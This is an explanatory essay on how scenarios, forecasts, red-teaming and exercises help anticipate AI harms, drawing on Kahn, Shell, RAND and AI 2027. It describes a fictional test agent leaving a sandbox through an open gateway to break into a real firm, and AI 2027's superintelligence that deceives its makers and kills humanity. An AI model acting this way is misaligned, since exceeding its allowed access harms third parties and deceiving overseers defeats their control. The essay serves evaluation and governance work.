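# Using scenarios of advanced AI to anticipate harms in evaluation and governance

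## What an AI harm scenario is and where the practice came from

An AI harm scenario is an imagined, causally connected account of how an artificial intelligence system could cause damage. Companies that build AI, institutes that test it and officials who regulate it use these scenarios to make plans, rehearse emergencies and design tests. The practice predates AI and comes from Cold War nuclear strategy, an oil company's planning department, and soldiers whose job was to think like the enemy.

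In this fictional example, a company is testing an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use a network on its own to complete a task. The task is a hacking exercise inside a closed network, where the agent must find a password on a practice server. An engineer has left a gateway to the internet open. The agent goes through it and finds a real firm's server with a name much like the practice server's. It breaks in and copies the customer files. The firm notices two days later and doesn't know whom to call. Real agents did comparable things in 2026.

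A planner at the company would compare this story with others, such as one in which the closed network holds and one in which a monitor stops the agent within a minute, and ask whether next year's testing programme is tolerable in all of them. An exercise designer would bring together the company's head of security, its lawyer, a government official and someone playing the victim firm, and give them the facts in the order they would arrive, starting with the firm's phone call. The designer wants to learn who has the authority to shut the agent down and how long the group takes to agree on it. A model evaluator would recreate the story with a sealed copy of the network, a gateway that looks open and a dummy server behind it, then run the agent a few hundred times and count how often it goes through the gateway.

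People often use "scenario" to refer to forecasts and threat models too. A scenario is an account of a chain of events, offered for thinking or planning, with or without a probability. Unlike a forecast, it need not claim that the events will happen. A threat model includes only what a defender needs to know: who or what causes the harm, by what route, and with what capabilities. For the story above, it would list an agent able to exploit software flaws, an open gateway, and a vulnerable server within reach, all of which the break-in requires.

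An evaluation tests an AI model under set conditions and records what the model did. Many evaluations resemble written exams, but the one with the dummy server is a staged evaluation, because it places the model in a constructed situation. In a tabletop exercise, participants take roles and rehearse a scenario through discussion, deciding how to respond as it unfolds. Red-teaming means probing a system, a plan or an organisation as an adversary would, to find where it fails. A red team might try to talk the agent into leaving its network, or look for the open gateway before the agent finds it.

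### Kahn and nuclear war

Herman Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He studied war between two nuclear-armed sides, which had never happened. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, describes how Kahn laid out alternative paths to such a war and convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. Kahn insisted that the paths were hypothetical, and he gave them no probabilities.

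In 1961 Kahn founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank, and in 1967 he and his colleague Anthony Wiener explained the uses of scenarios in a text now available as Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. They wrote that a scenario describes a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to the situation in question. Scenarios, they argued, counter "carry-over" thinking, the habit of treating the year 2000 as a slightly altered 1965, and force analysts to work through details they could skip in an abstract discussion. Where real examples are few, scenarios can serve as "artificial 'case histories'". Kahn and Wiener conceded that scenarios may do little or nothing for the possibilities they leave out.

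Critics had complained that scenarios could be so far from reality as to mislead. Kahn and Wiener answered that nobody uses a scenario to predict, and that critics could hardly be certain a scenario was divorced from a reality that had not yet arrived. They valued plausibility but warned against considering only the most plausible cases, since history tends to include events that observers would have dismissed beforehand. This is a fair defence, but if a scenario predicts nothing, no event can refute it, so its value has to lie in how it affects the people who use it.

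### Wack and Shell

*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces the technique's move from nuclear defence projects into corporate planning from the late 1960s. Royal Dutch Shell became the famous case. In 1965 the oil company introduced a computer-driven system that planned the whole business six years ahead, assuming the world would go on much as before. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), which draws on interviews with almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario work, reports that in the same year the company told an executive, Ted Newland, to think about the future. Pierre Wack, a planner from Shell's French company, joined the London team in 1971. Newland and Wack both knew Kahn's work and that of a French school that wrote about the future as it ought to be. They chose to write plausible stories without assigning probabilities or favouring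 an ending.

The fullest account of what followed is Wack's own, and much of it describes failure. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) says that the first set, four futures from 1971, was consistent and fully quantified, but that Shell's top managers could do nothing with it because it put figures on uncertainties everyone could already see. His team then worked out what each oil-producing country would want. Saudi Arabia, for instance, would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, which gave it a reason to leave oil in the ground. No major exporter had both large reserves and a great need for money, so none had a motive to pump as much as the demand forecasts required. Wack called such a development "predetermined" and compared it to the flood that follows heavy rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who has seen the rain knows that the flood will reach the cities downstream within days.

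The next set of scenarios, in September 1972, had two families. In one, the oil supply was disrupted around 1975. In the other, the world had enough oil, and these scenarios were meant to show managers what they would have to believe to expect no disruption. One of them required three miracles: big discoveries in every oil region at once, governments willing to exhaust their reserves for money they could not use, and no war, accident or surge in demand while the industry had no spare capacity. The presentations impressed people, but Wack estimated that in the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios.

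That result changed Wack's idea of what scenarios were for. Managers make decisions using a mental model of the business, and he now aimed to change that model, because a document that left it intact would be "like water on a stone". He argued that the future was no longer stable enough for any single projection to be right, so he did not think better forecasts were the answer. Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019) quotes a passage in which Wack gives scenarios two purposes, understanding risk and discovering options one did not know one had, and ranks the second higher in the long run.

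The method owes its fame to the oil shock of October 1973, when Arab producers imposed an embargo and prices shot up. Shell (2013), looking back on four decades of its scenarios, claims that its decision makers "were mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". That is the company's account of its own success, and other evidence complicates it. The 1972 scenarios put the disruption two years too late. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, went back to the scenario books for his memoir, *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). He reports that the highest oil price in the January 1973 set was $6.15 a barrel, in a scenario entitled "Energy Crisis". His own best guess before he joined had been $10 to $12, and he recalls that the actual rise was in line with what he had expected, so his estimate seems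 to have been more accurate on price than any of the scenarios.

Historians also disagree about how much the scenarios changed at Shell. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, reports that Fosbrook doubts they affected the company's operating strategy at all, but argues from Wack's papers that they did have influence. Turnbull adds that other oil companies were also warning governments of shortages, which makes it hard to credit Shell's foresight to the scenario method. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article in favour of scenario planning, says Shell ignored its first scenarios because too few senior leaders had helped make them.

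The clearest case of scenarios influencing Shell's investments is awkward for admirers of the method. According to Jefferson, the 1971 set included a future with much more coal and nuclear power, and Shell's head of planning later said this work had led directly to the group's investments in both. As one of those investments, Shell took a half share in a reactor business in 1973. It sold its share in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices.

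All this evidence comes from one company, with no comparison group, and largely from people who took part. Jefferson and Wack disagree about when the team introduced its best-known image, "the rapids". Wack places it in the 1973 scenarios and Jefferson in October 1974. Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art*, notes that Wack's articles are among the most cited in the field but that little empirical research has followed them up. The oil shock case shows that a planning team can foresee a large change and still struggle to get its own company to act, but it is not enough to establish whether scenarios in general improve foresight or decisions.

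### Red teams

Red-teaming has a separate origin. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to military war-gaming, in which one group played the enemy to expose weaknesses in a plan and challenge the institution's assumptions. Cybersecurity specialists adopted the idea, and their red teams simulate break-ins to find flaws before real intruders do. AI developers then applied it to language models, usually by writing prompts meant to provoke harmful output.

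The military origin still influences how people red-team AI. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that red-teamers still tend to picture a threat as a hostile person trying to break the system, and that this leads them to overlook other harms. The agent in the opening story fits that picture badly, because nobody attacked the company and the agent was doing the task it was given.

### Why AI governance took up these methods

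Kahn turned to invented cases because he had no real ones, and people who work on advanced AI are often in the same position. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), an early account of the trend in security policy, connects it with the attacks of September 11, 2001, which a congressional investigation attributed to a "failure of imagination". US agencies had received warnings about aircraft as weapons but had not acted, because they found the plot highly unlikely and in effect treated its probability as zero. Montgomery and Nelson argue that the probabilities of conflicts involving AI are nearly impossible to calculate. Policymakers therefore switched to what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls possibilistic thinking, in which they ask how bad an outcome would be and set aside how likely it is.

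Timing is the other reason. In the opening story, the first hard evidence that the agent will leave its network is a break-in at a firm that never agreed to take part. A regulator who waits for a track record has to let the first case happen, which may be unacceptable if the harm spreads quickly or cannot be undone. Rules also take so long to write that developers can release several generations of models while a legislature works on a single law, so its drafters have to plan for systems that do not yet exist. Shell's planners had a milder form of the same problem, since an oil project takes longer to build and pay for itself than the six years their planning system covered.

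Policymakers still need a way to decide which scenarios to take seriously. Montgomery and Nelson propose a "minimal rewrite of the future", meaning that a scenario should avoid heroic assumptions about technology and stay within what existing institutions could do. For example, they would exclude scenarios that assume machine-learning methods that do not yet exist. This rule keeps out fantasy, but it is in tension with Kahn and Wiener's warning about history. In 2020, it would probably have excluded a scenario in which an AI agent breaks into a company without being asked to.

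### Three claims for scenarios

The most modest claim advocates make for scenarios is that they help people think of possibilities they would otherwise have missed. This is Kahn's argument against carry-over thinking. A vivid scenario could also have the opposite effect, by focusing people's attention on the one story it tells.

They also claim that scenarios improve decisions. This needs separate evidence, because at Shell in 1972 the scenarios caught the attention of top management but most of the company carried on as before. Success stories also need careful interpretation. The MIT Sloan Management Review article describes a chemical producer that tested its supply-chain strategy against four scenarios around 2011 and gave priority to projects that worked in several of them. By mid-2014 those projects had advanced smoothly, while the company was suspending projects that suited only one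 scenario. But the managers had chosen to favour the first group, so its progress is weak evidence that they had chosen well.

The remaining claim is that scenarios prepare institutions to respond. The same article calls scenario work a dress rehearsal that helps an organisation recognise a change sooner, and Shell made the same point in retrospect when it described its executives as mentally prepared. Exercises provide some of the best support for this claim. Montgomery and Nelson cite Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States, which showed that medical facilities lacked spare capacity and exposed conflicts between state and federal authorities. Finding such problems is useful, but someone still has to fix them, and it may take a second exercise or a real emergency to find out whether anyone did.

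## How a scenario differs from a prediction

The word "scenario" now often covers predictions, although Kahn and Wiener said that nobody uses a scenario to predict. In *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), Börjeson and colleagues counted forecasts as scenarios because many practitioners already did, and noted that Kahn and Wiener would have rejected this use. The disagreement matters because events can show a forecast to be wrong but not other kinds of scenario, which can only fail in other ways.

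### Three questions about the future

Börjeson and colleagues sort scenarios by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, explorative scenarios address what can happen, and normative scenarios address how to reach a given target. Each category has two types, whose names also appear in the online guide *Scenario methods*.

The two predictive types of scenario are forecasts and what-ifs. "An AI agent will break into an outside firm during a test before the end of 2027" is a forecast. "If a company leaves a gateway open, its agent will go through it" is a what-if, because the prediction depends on a condition.

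Explorative scenarios are either external or strategic. An external scenario deals with things the user cannot control, such as how far the price of hacking agents falls. A strategic scenario includes the user's choices. For example, a regulator might explore what could happen if it required companies to register their riskiest tests.

Normative scenarios start from a target, such as no break-ins by 2028. A preserving scenario reaches the target by adjusting existing arrangements, for example with stronger access controls on test networks. A transforming scenario is based on the assumption that those arrangements stand in the way of the target, so it changes them, perhaps by moving every dangerous test to a government site.

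Most AI harm scenarios are explorative. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) used this type in *Anticipating Impacts*, asking 119 people to write short stories, set five years ahead, about generative AI harming the news. They argue that scenario-writing should aim for plausibility, since nobody can predict how a technology and a society will develop together.

Whether a text is a scenario or a prediction depends on how people use it, so its category can change after publication. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, give the example of *The Limits to Growth*, a report built on a computer model of population and resources. The model calculated where the world was heading if nothing fundamental changed. Goeminne and Mutombo say that people misunderstood the purpose of such information. Readers who overlooked the condition took the result as a prediction.

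### Possible, plausible and probable

Futures researchers often draw nested cones that widen from the present. The outer cone contains the possible futures, a narrower one inside it contains the plausible futures, and the innermost contains the probable ones. Preferable futures can lie anywhere in the cones, because they depend on what people value.

Calling an event possible means that nothing known rules it out. A critic can refute that claim by finding something that does. For example, the claim that an agent could leave a test computer over the network is wrong if the computer has no network connection of any kind. A claim that an event is possible isn't refuted just because the event hasn't happened, however much time has passed.

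Calling a story plausible is a stronger claim. The events have to be consistent with each other, and each needs a cause that could really operate. Wack's team at Shell used this standard when they pointed out that one comfortable oil scenario needed three miracles. A story fails this standard if one of its steps has no cause or someone in it acts against their own interests for no reason, but not because the events never occur. Kieslich and colleagues told their participants to be creative, specific, believable and plausible, and paid a bonus for the tenth of the stories they judged best. They didn't have to wait five years to do this, because they were judging the quality of each account against what people know now. Better knowledge can later make a plausible story implausible, or the reverse.

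A claim about probability needs a defined event and a deadline. The AI company Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to define the prediction tightly enough for events to falsify it. Its author gave the prediction a probability of about 6%. The deadline has not yet passed. If powerful AI does arrive in time, the 6% will look too low, but one such event cannot refute it, because about six in every hundred events given that probability should occur.

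Forecasters therefore measure their accuracy over many questions. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 6% forecast would score 0.0036 if powerful AI doesn't arrive and 0.8836 if it does. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that promotes scenario planning for AI, cites a slightly better score of 0.207 for forecasts on yes-or-no AI questions at the public forecasting site Metaculus.

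A normative scenario is flawed if its steps would not lead to its target or if the target is not worth reaching. A scenario that describes how to end break-ins by 2028 can be sound even if nobody follows it and the break-ins continue.

Many disputes about AI harm come from confusing what is plausible with what is probable. An advocate describes something that could happen, and the audience takes it as a prediction. A critic then shows that the scenario is improbable and believes this refutes the advocate, who claimed only that it was plausible. The critic's objection may still be relevant, because advocates often want funding or a new law, and plausibility alone may not justify either.

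### The arithmetic of stories and routes

Suppose the story of the escaping agent has five links. An engineer leaves a gateway open, the agent goes through it, it breaks into a real firm's server, it copies the customer files, and the firm takes two days to notice. Give each link a probability of 80%, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

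The story as a whole is unlikely even though each step is likely. Its probability also depends heavily on the figure for each step, rising to 59% if each step is given 90% and falling to 17% if each is given 70%. Cutting the last two steps, so that the story ends with the break-in, raises the original 33% to 51%. Adding a detail can never make a story more probable, even if it makes the story more convincing.

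Any scenario becomes very improbable once it has enough detail. Convergence Analysis describes work by Kilian and colleagues that lists 14 open questions about advanced AI, with 47 possible answers in total. Choosing one answer to each question gives 15,116,544 different scenarios. Even a scenario a thousand times as probable as the average one would have a probability below 0.01%. Rejecting scenarios for being improbable would therefore mean rejecting all of these, including the one that comes true.

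A type of harm can be fairly likely even when each scenario that leads to it is unlikely. Suppose an agent could end up breaking into an outside firm by ten independent routes, such as an open gateway, a leaked password or a mistyped address, and each route has a 3% chance of leading to a break-in in a given year. The chance of no break-in is 0.97^10, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one. A reviewer who considered the ten scenarios separately could reasonably dismiss each as unlikely and overlook the combined risk.

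The chance that at least one route occurs depends on whether the routes are independent. If all ten came from the same mistake and always occurred together, the chance would be only 3%. If no two could occur in the same year, it would be 30%. Real routes usually share some causes, such as a careless security team, so an estimate has to account for how they are connected.

A longer period makes a harm more likely, just as extra routes to it do. Convergence Analysis points out that a 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a century. A detailed scenario can therefore be unlikely while the harm it illustrates is a serious risk. A frightening scenario can also illustrate a harm with only one or two routes, all of them unlikely. Readers can't tell which case applies from the scenario alone, so they have to look for other routes to the harm.

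### Whether a scenario has to be probable to be useful

Advocates of scenarios often say that a scenario need not be probable to be useful. The argument has four premises:

1. Preparing for an unlikely event can be worth the cost if the harm would be large and the preparation would reduce it.
2. Preparing for one story also helps against other stories that exploit the same weakness.
3. Nobody can give trustworthy probabilities for the effects of a new technology.
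4. Planners can choose scenarios and act on them without judging how probable they are.

The conclusion is that planners can leave probability out.

The first premise is the usual reason for buying insurance. The second holds because a harm that can happen by several routes is more likely than any one of them, but it doesn't apply to measures that address only one route. A monitor on outgoing traffic would catch an agent whether it left through an open gateway or with a stolen password, but a rule against similar server names would prevent only one kind of accident.

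There is good evidence for the third premise, most of it from before 2025. Convergence Analysis cites a large survey in which AI researchers' answers varied with the wording of the question, and a tournament in which AI experts and forecasters with strong records debated for months and still disagreed about the risk of extinction. Unreliable numbers are a reason to distrust precise probabilities, but not to treat all scenarios as equally likely, because people may still have good grounds to think one event more likely than another when they can't put a number on either.

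The fourth premise fails as soon as money is short. Suppose a company can afford either a traffic monitor, which would stop an agent escaping, or stricter staff checks, which would stop an employee stealing the model. The two cost the same and each would work perfectly. If the escape and the theft would be equally harmful, buying the monitor makes sense only if the escape is more probable. If the theft would do four times the damage, the escape must be more than four times as probable to justify the monitor. By choosing one, the managers commit themselves to a view about probability, even if they never mention it.

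Even a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well in every scenario considered, depends on a judgment about which scenarios to consider. A workshop that picks four futures leaves out many others, and calling a future implausible often means that it seemed too unlikely to consider. Montgomery and Nelson's rule against heroic assumptions about technology has the same effect, since planners who exclude a scenario prepare as if its probability were close to zero. Convergence Analysis acknowledges that although an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, most will work only in some, and planners then have to decide which group of scenarios is more likely.

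One use of a story doesn't depend on how likely the story is. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes speculation about the future from the philosopher's thought experiment, which tests an idea against an imagined case whether or not the case could ever occur. A company can test its emergency plan the same way. A plan that doesn't specify who may shut down an agent at three in the morning has a gap, however rare night-time emergencies are. But the company needs some idea of how rare they are to decide whether to pay for a night shift.

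A low probability doesn't disqualify a scenario, but that doesn't mean planners can do without judgements of probability. Planners who think they have avoided them have usually made them without writing them down, which makes those judgements harder for anyone else to challenge.

### RAND's advice on forecasts

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, examines forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios for planning, instead of treating the forecasts as point estimates (single best figures to optimise a plan around).

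Sarma and colleagues give evidence that a single figure is a weak foundation. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but a gap of 69 years is hard to explain by that alone. Sarma and colleagues add that framing the question differently can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

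They want planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially where preparation is lacking. They argue that governments need plans for AGI even if it seems unlikely, as they do for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of September 11. They also warn against planning around comfortable futures just because they seem probable.

Planners still have to rank scenarios, because a scenario must count as plausible to get onto the list, and an agency with ten planners and thirty plausible scenarios must choose among them. Sarma and colleagues keep a role for evidence about likelihood by recommending triggers, which are observable events that should make planners revise their assumptions. For example, planners who had assumed that advanced AI would arrive slowly would have to reconsider if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several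 weeks on their own, or if they substantially automated more than half of AI research. An agency can therefore start with a rough ranking and correct it, which seems more realistic than waiting for experts to agree on a probability.

Sarma and colleagues also ask forecasters for conditional forecasts. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official decide what to do, because it doesn't show whether any available action would change that chance. In Börjeson and colleagues' terms, officials need more what-if and strategic scenarios and fewer plain forecasts.

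The RAND report discloses that large language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting, while the researchers supplied outlines, checked facts and revised. The researchers report that the drafts cited papers that did not exist and made claims more confidently than the sources supported. They say they checked every citation and take responsibility for remaining errors. They also acknowledge that the models might share blind spots, which is a particular worry in a report about the future of AI. The report includes no experiment testing whether agencies that follow its advice plan better, so its recommendations have to be judged on their reasoning.

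### AI 2027 as scenario and forecast

The distinction between scenario and prediction is hardest to apply to *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that comes close to automating all its programming in early 2027. China steals its model, and by December OpenBrain has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every mental task. The AI shows signs of having its own goals, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company races on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, adopts a safer design and keeps control of the AI.

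In *50*, an episode of his AI safety podcast, Filan (2026) interviewed Eli Lifland about how the group built the story. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the project. Thomas Larsen joined full time around the middle of that year, and Romeo Dean worked part time on the forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The group's launch text, quoted in Manuel's forum post *AI 2027*, lists trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback among the story's sources.

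The group worked out most of its computing forecast early and used the figures in the story. For the AI's goals, it listed several hypotheses and used the one it thought most likely. But the published forecasts of when AI would take over programming, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came late. Moving those events to 2028 or 2029 would have required extensive rewriting, so these forecasts served mainly to explain the group's reasoning. The date in the title came from Kokotajlo's median estimate when the work began.

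By publication his median for AGI had moved to 2028, and Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030. Lifland told Filan that everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. A year can be the most likely one and still fall before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over several decades. Then 2027 is the most likely single year, but the median is well into the 2030s and there is an 85% chance that 2027 is wrong.

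Lifland said the aim was to make the story as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Always choosing the most likely next event would not have achieved this. He gave the example of something extraordinary that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who follows the most likely path will never include it, because in any given month it probably won't happen. But the chance of it not happening for three years is only about 33% (0.97^36). Choosing the most likely outcome each month therefore produces a calmer story than the future is likely to be. Lifland thought the group had probably included too few strange events, though he recognized that critics can attack any particular one as far-fetched.

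The authors' estimates imply that the full story was improbable. Lifland recalled giving the AI's particular goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and said that many of the authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. If we take the higher figures and assume that the AI's goals don't affect the chance that it kills everyone, the two details together have a probability of 10%. Including the date, the theft by China and the biological weapon would lower it further.

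### Why readers took it as a forecast

*AI 2027* gave readers good reason to take it as a prediction. The launch text began "We predict" and called the scenario "our best guess". The website listed its authors' forecasting credentials, including Lifland's first place on a RAND forecasting leaderboard. Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, presented the scenario as the sequel to a 2021 post in which Kokotajlo had described the next five years of AI with striking accuracy. When Sun asked how the scenario differed from science fiction, Kokotajlo answered that he had been trying to guess what would actually happen.

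Kokotajlo and Lifland also wrote in their launch post that they were "highly uncertain" and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". Alexander's subtitle was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". A year in a title is easier to remember than a subtitle that qualifies it. Lifland told Filan that the name had contributed to readers fixing on 2027 more than the group had expected. Some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the authors' median forecast. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post about how its forecasts had changed, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings".

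The form of *AI 2027* also made it look more like a prediction. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, contrasts Kokotajlo's 2021 post, which follows a single path, with sets of scenarios that branch, such as Shell's. Several branches make it obvious that the writer is exploring what could happen. *AI 2027* follows one path until it splits into two endings, and readers can't tell from a sentence in the story whether its author thinks it 80% likely or 10%. It has a second ending partly because the group worried that a single one would make them seem more confident than they were.

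Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* recommends reading the scenario both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to persuade. The classification by Börjeson and colleagues is more precise and allows one study to combine several types. The broad claims of *AI 2027* about timing and speed are predictive. Many of its details, such as the AI's exact goals, illustrate one of several possibilities, as an explorative scenario does. The slowdown ending is close to normative, because Lifland says the group wanted to show what success would look like. They tried to write a version in which humanity had more than a few months to make its AI safe, but could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic. That failure may be more useful to a planner than the predicted date, because it points to political conditions that would have to change.

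### Grading the story against 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo measured how fast AI was progressing relative to the scenario in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). A score of 100% would mean that AI was progressing as fast as in the scenario, and 50% that it was progressing half as fast. Their overall score for the quantitative predictions was about 65%, and they judged most of the qualitative ones to be on pace.

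The average combines very different results. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software faults, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, while the leading company in the story reached that valuation in June. The leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, instead of three to nine months as in the story.

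The authors used the grade to calculate a new date for superintelligence, which arrives in the story in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those 32 months become 49, which moves the date to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and arrived at mid-2030.

In a mid-2026 update to its forecasts, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed, closer to the scenario than the earlier assessment had found. Stretching the scenario's timeline in the same simple way would put superintelligence between spring 2028 and early 2029.

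These percentages depend heavily on how the predictions are counted. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. The 65% comes from averaging by category, a sensible way to keep those seven from dominating. Treating all 15 equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures how long a programming task can be, in human working time, before an AI system's success rate drops below 80%. Progress on this measure was at 104% of the pace of a central path in the AI Futures Project's original model, but only 66% of the pace on the graph it had published, which contained an error. The baseline also affects the grade for how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's randomised trial, published after *AI 2027*, found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, and the AI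 Futures Project lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025. It told a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Under a critical post at Second Thoughts, a member of the project said that the score of 17% on this item came mostly from that correction, not from slow progress since. They added that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

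### What such a grade measures

The grade measures speed along a path the authors had already chosen. It is good evidence about whether they understood the industry's near-term pace, and 65% is a respectable result for a detailed story about a fast-moving technology. Other forecasters also made errors in a survey about 2025. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%, and they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

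The accuracy of AI 2027's predictions for 2025 is much weaker evidence about the harm it describes than about AI capabilities. Nothing in 2025 could test whether a superintelligence would deceive its makers, because the story sets that in 2027. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that claims about capability get careful grades, while nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" (has the goals its makers intended) until something goes badly wrong. Even the modest safety prediction for 2025 was hard to grade. The story predicted no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, except where users provoked them, but that year the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calls this a potential counterexample but does not settle how far it counts, since users had prompted some of the behaviour.

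Being right about benchmarks doesn't guarantee being right about the date either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because one of them thinks the tests are a poor guide to it. Another commenter on the grading quoted Alexander's review of an older forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing power, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. That error and a few smaller ones in the same direction threw off the whole estimate. A grade that averaged the accuracy of her inputs could have hidden how much the estimate depended on one of them.

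Lifland also told Filan that Peter Johnson and a blogger who writes as titotal had found real problems in the timing model behind *AI 2027*, and that the group changed the model in response. He rejected titotal's broader argument that such exercises have little value. The grading can't settle that dispute, because a scenario's accuracy doesn't show whether it helped people prepare.

The pace method also makes the story hard to prove wrong. If progress is slow, the authors move the events to a later year and keep the plot. They allow that reality may go in another direction entirely, but a percentage of the predicted speed can't express that. The timing claim can be clearly tested at the end of 2027 by whether a superintelligence exists. Lifland told Filan he thought Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by then, so a miss would not surprise Kokotajlo.

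## Putting probabilities and losses on imagined harms

Planners who rank scenarios already judge how probable they are, and insurers make such judgements openly, in numbers. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a regular procedure for doing the same with catastrophes caused by advanced AI. One group would invent the catastrophes. Underwriters, the specialists who decide which risks an insurer takes on and at what price, would then estimate the probability of each one and the loss it would cause.

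The proposal divides harmful events into those people have observed, those someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those nobody has yet imagined. An estimate based on past losses covers only the observed events and in effect counts the rest as zero. Carpenter and colleagues call this the Lucretius problem, Nassim Taleb's name for the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing on record. Drug regulators have an easier task because they know what liver damage looks like and what losses result from it, and mainly need to find out how often a new drug causes it. With advanced AI, analysts lack both the probabilities and a full list of the events that need them.

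### Writers and underwriters

An agency, which could be a government office, an insurer or a non-profit, begins each round by describing one catastrophe in detail. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it in twenty New York subway cars, and 5,000 people ride in them before the subway shuts down. The agency sends the story to a community of underwriters, who estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. They also keep their estimates for real events up to date. The agency combines the two sets of figures into a single risk estimate, publishes it with the story and starts the next round. Each round moves one event from the unimagined group to the imagined group.

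A good story also has a turning point at which someone could have prevented the loss. In the subway example, the AI company could notice the request for a nerve agent and alert the security services, who would then watch the laboratories. Carpenter and colleagues count such countermeasures among the most important benefits of the exercise. They can be useful even if the underwriters' figures are wrong.

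Carpenter and colleagues want different people to do the writing and the estimating because a frightening story can lead to a bad decision. A regulator who believed an exaggerated estimate might ban or delay a useful technology. Underwriters who had no part in writing the story are freer to call it far-fetched and give it a very low probability. But the assumption that they will do so is built into the paper's mathematics, where the underwriters' error gets smaller as the imagined catastrophe gets larger. Carpenter and colleagues also work through the case in which the underwriters are as anxious as the writers. The procedure would then raise a false alarm that an analyst who had never heard the story could avoid.

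The separation may also be hard to maintain, because the agency publishes the underwriters' figures after every round and its writers can learn which kinds of story get high estimates.

### The terrorism-insurance precedent

The United States already runs part of this procedure for terrorism. In 2002, after September 11, Congress created a programme under which the federal government shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks. Insurers normally predict losses from past claims, but according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), there have been too few attacks for that to work. Every year since 2017, the Treasury has therefore described an invented attack in its survey of insurers, known as the data call, and asked what the attack would cost them.

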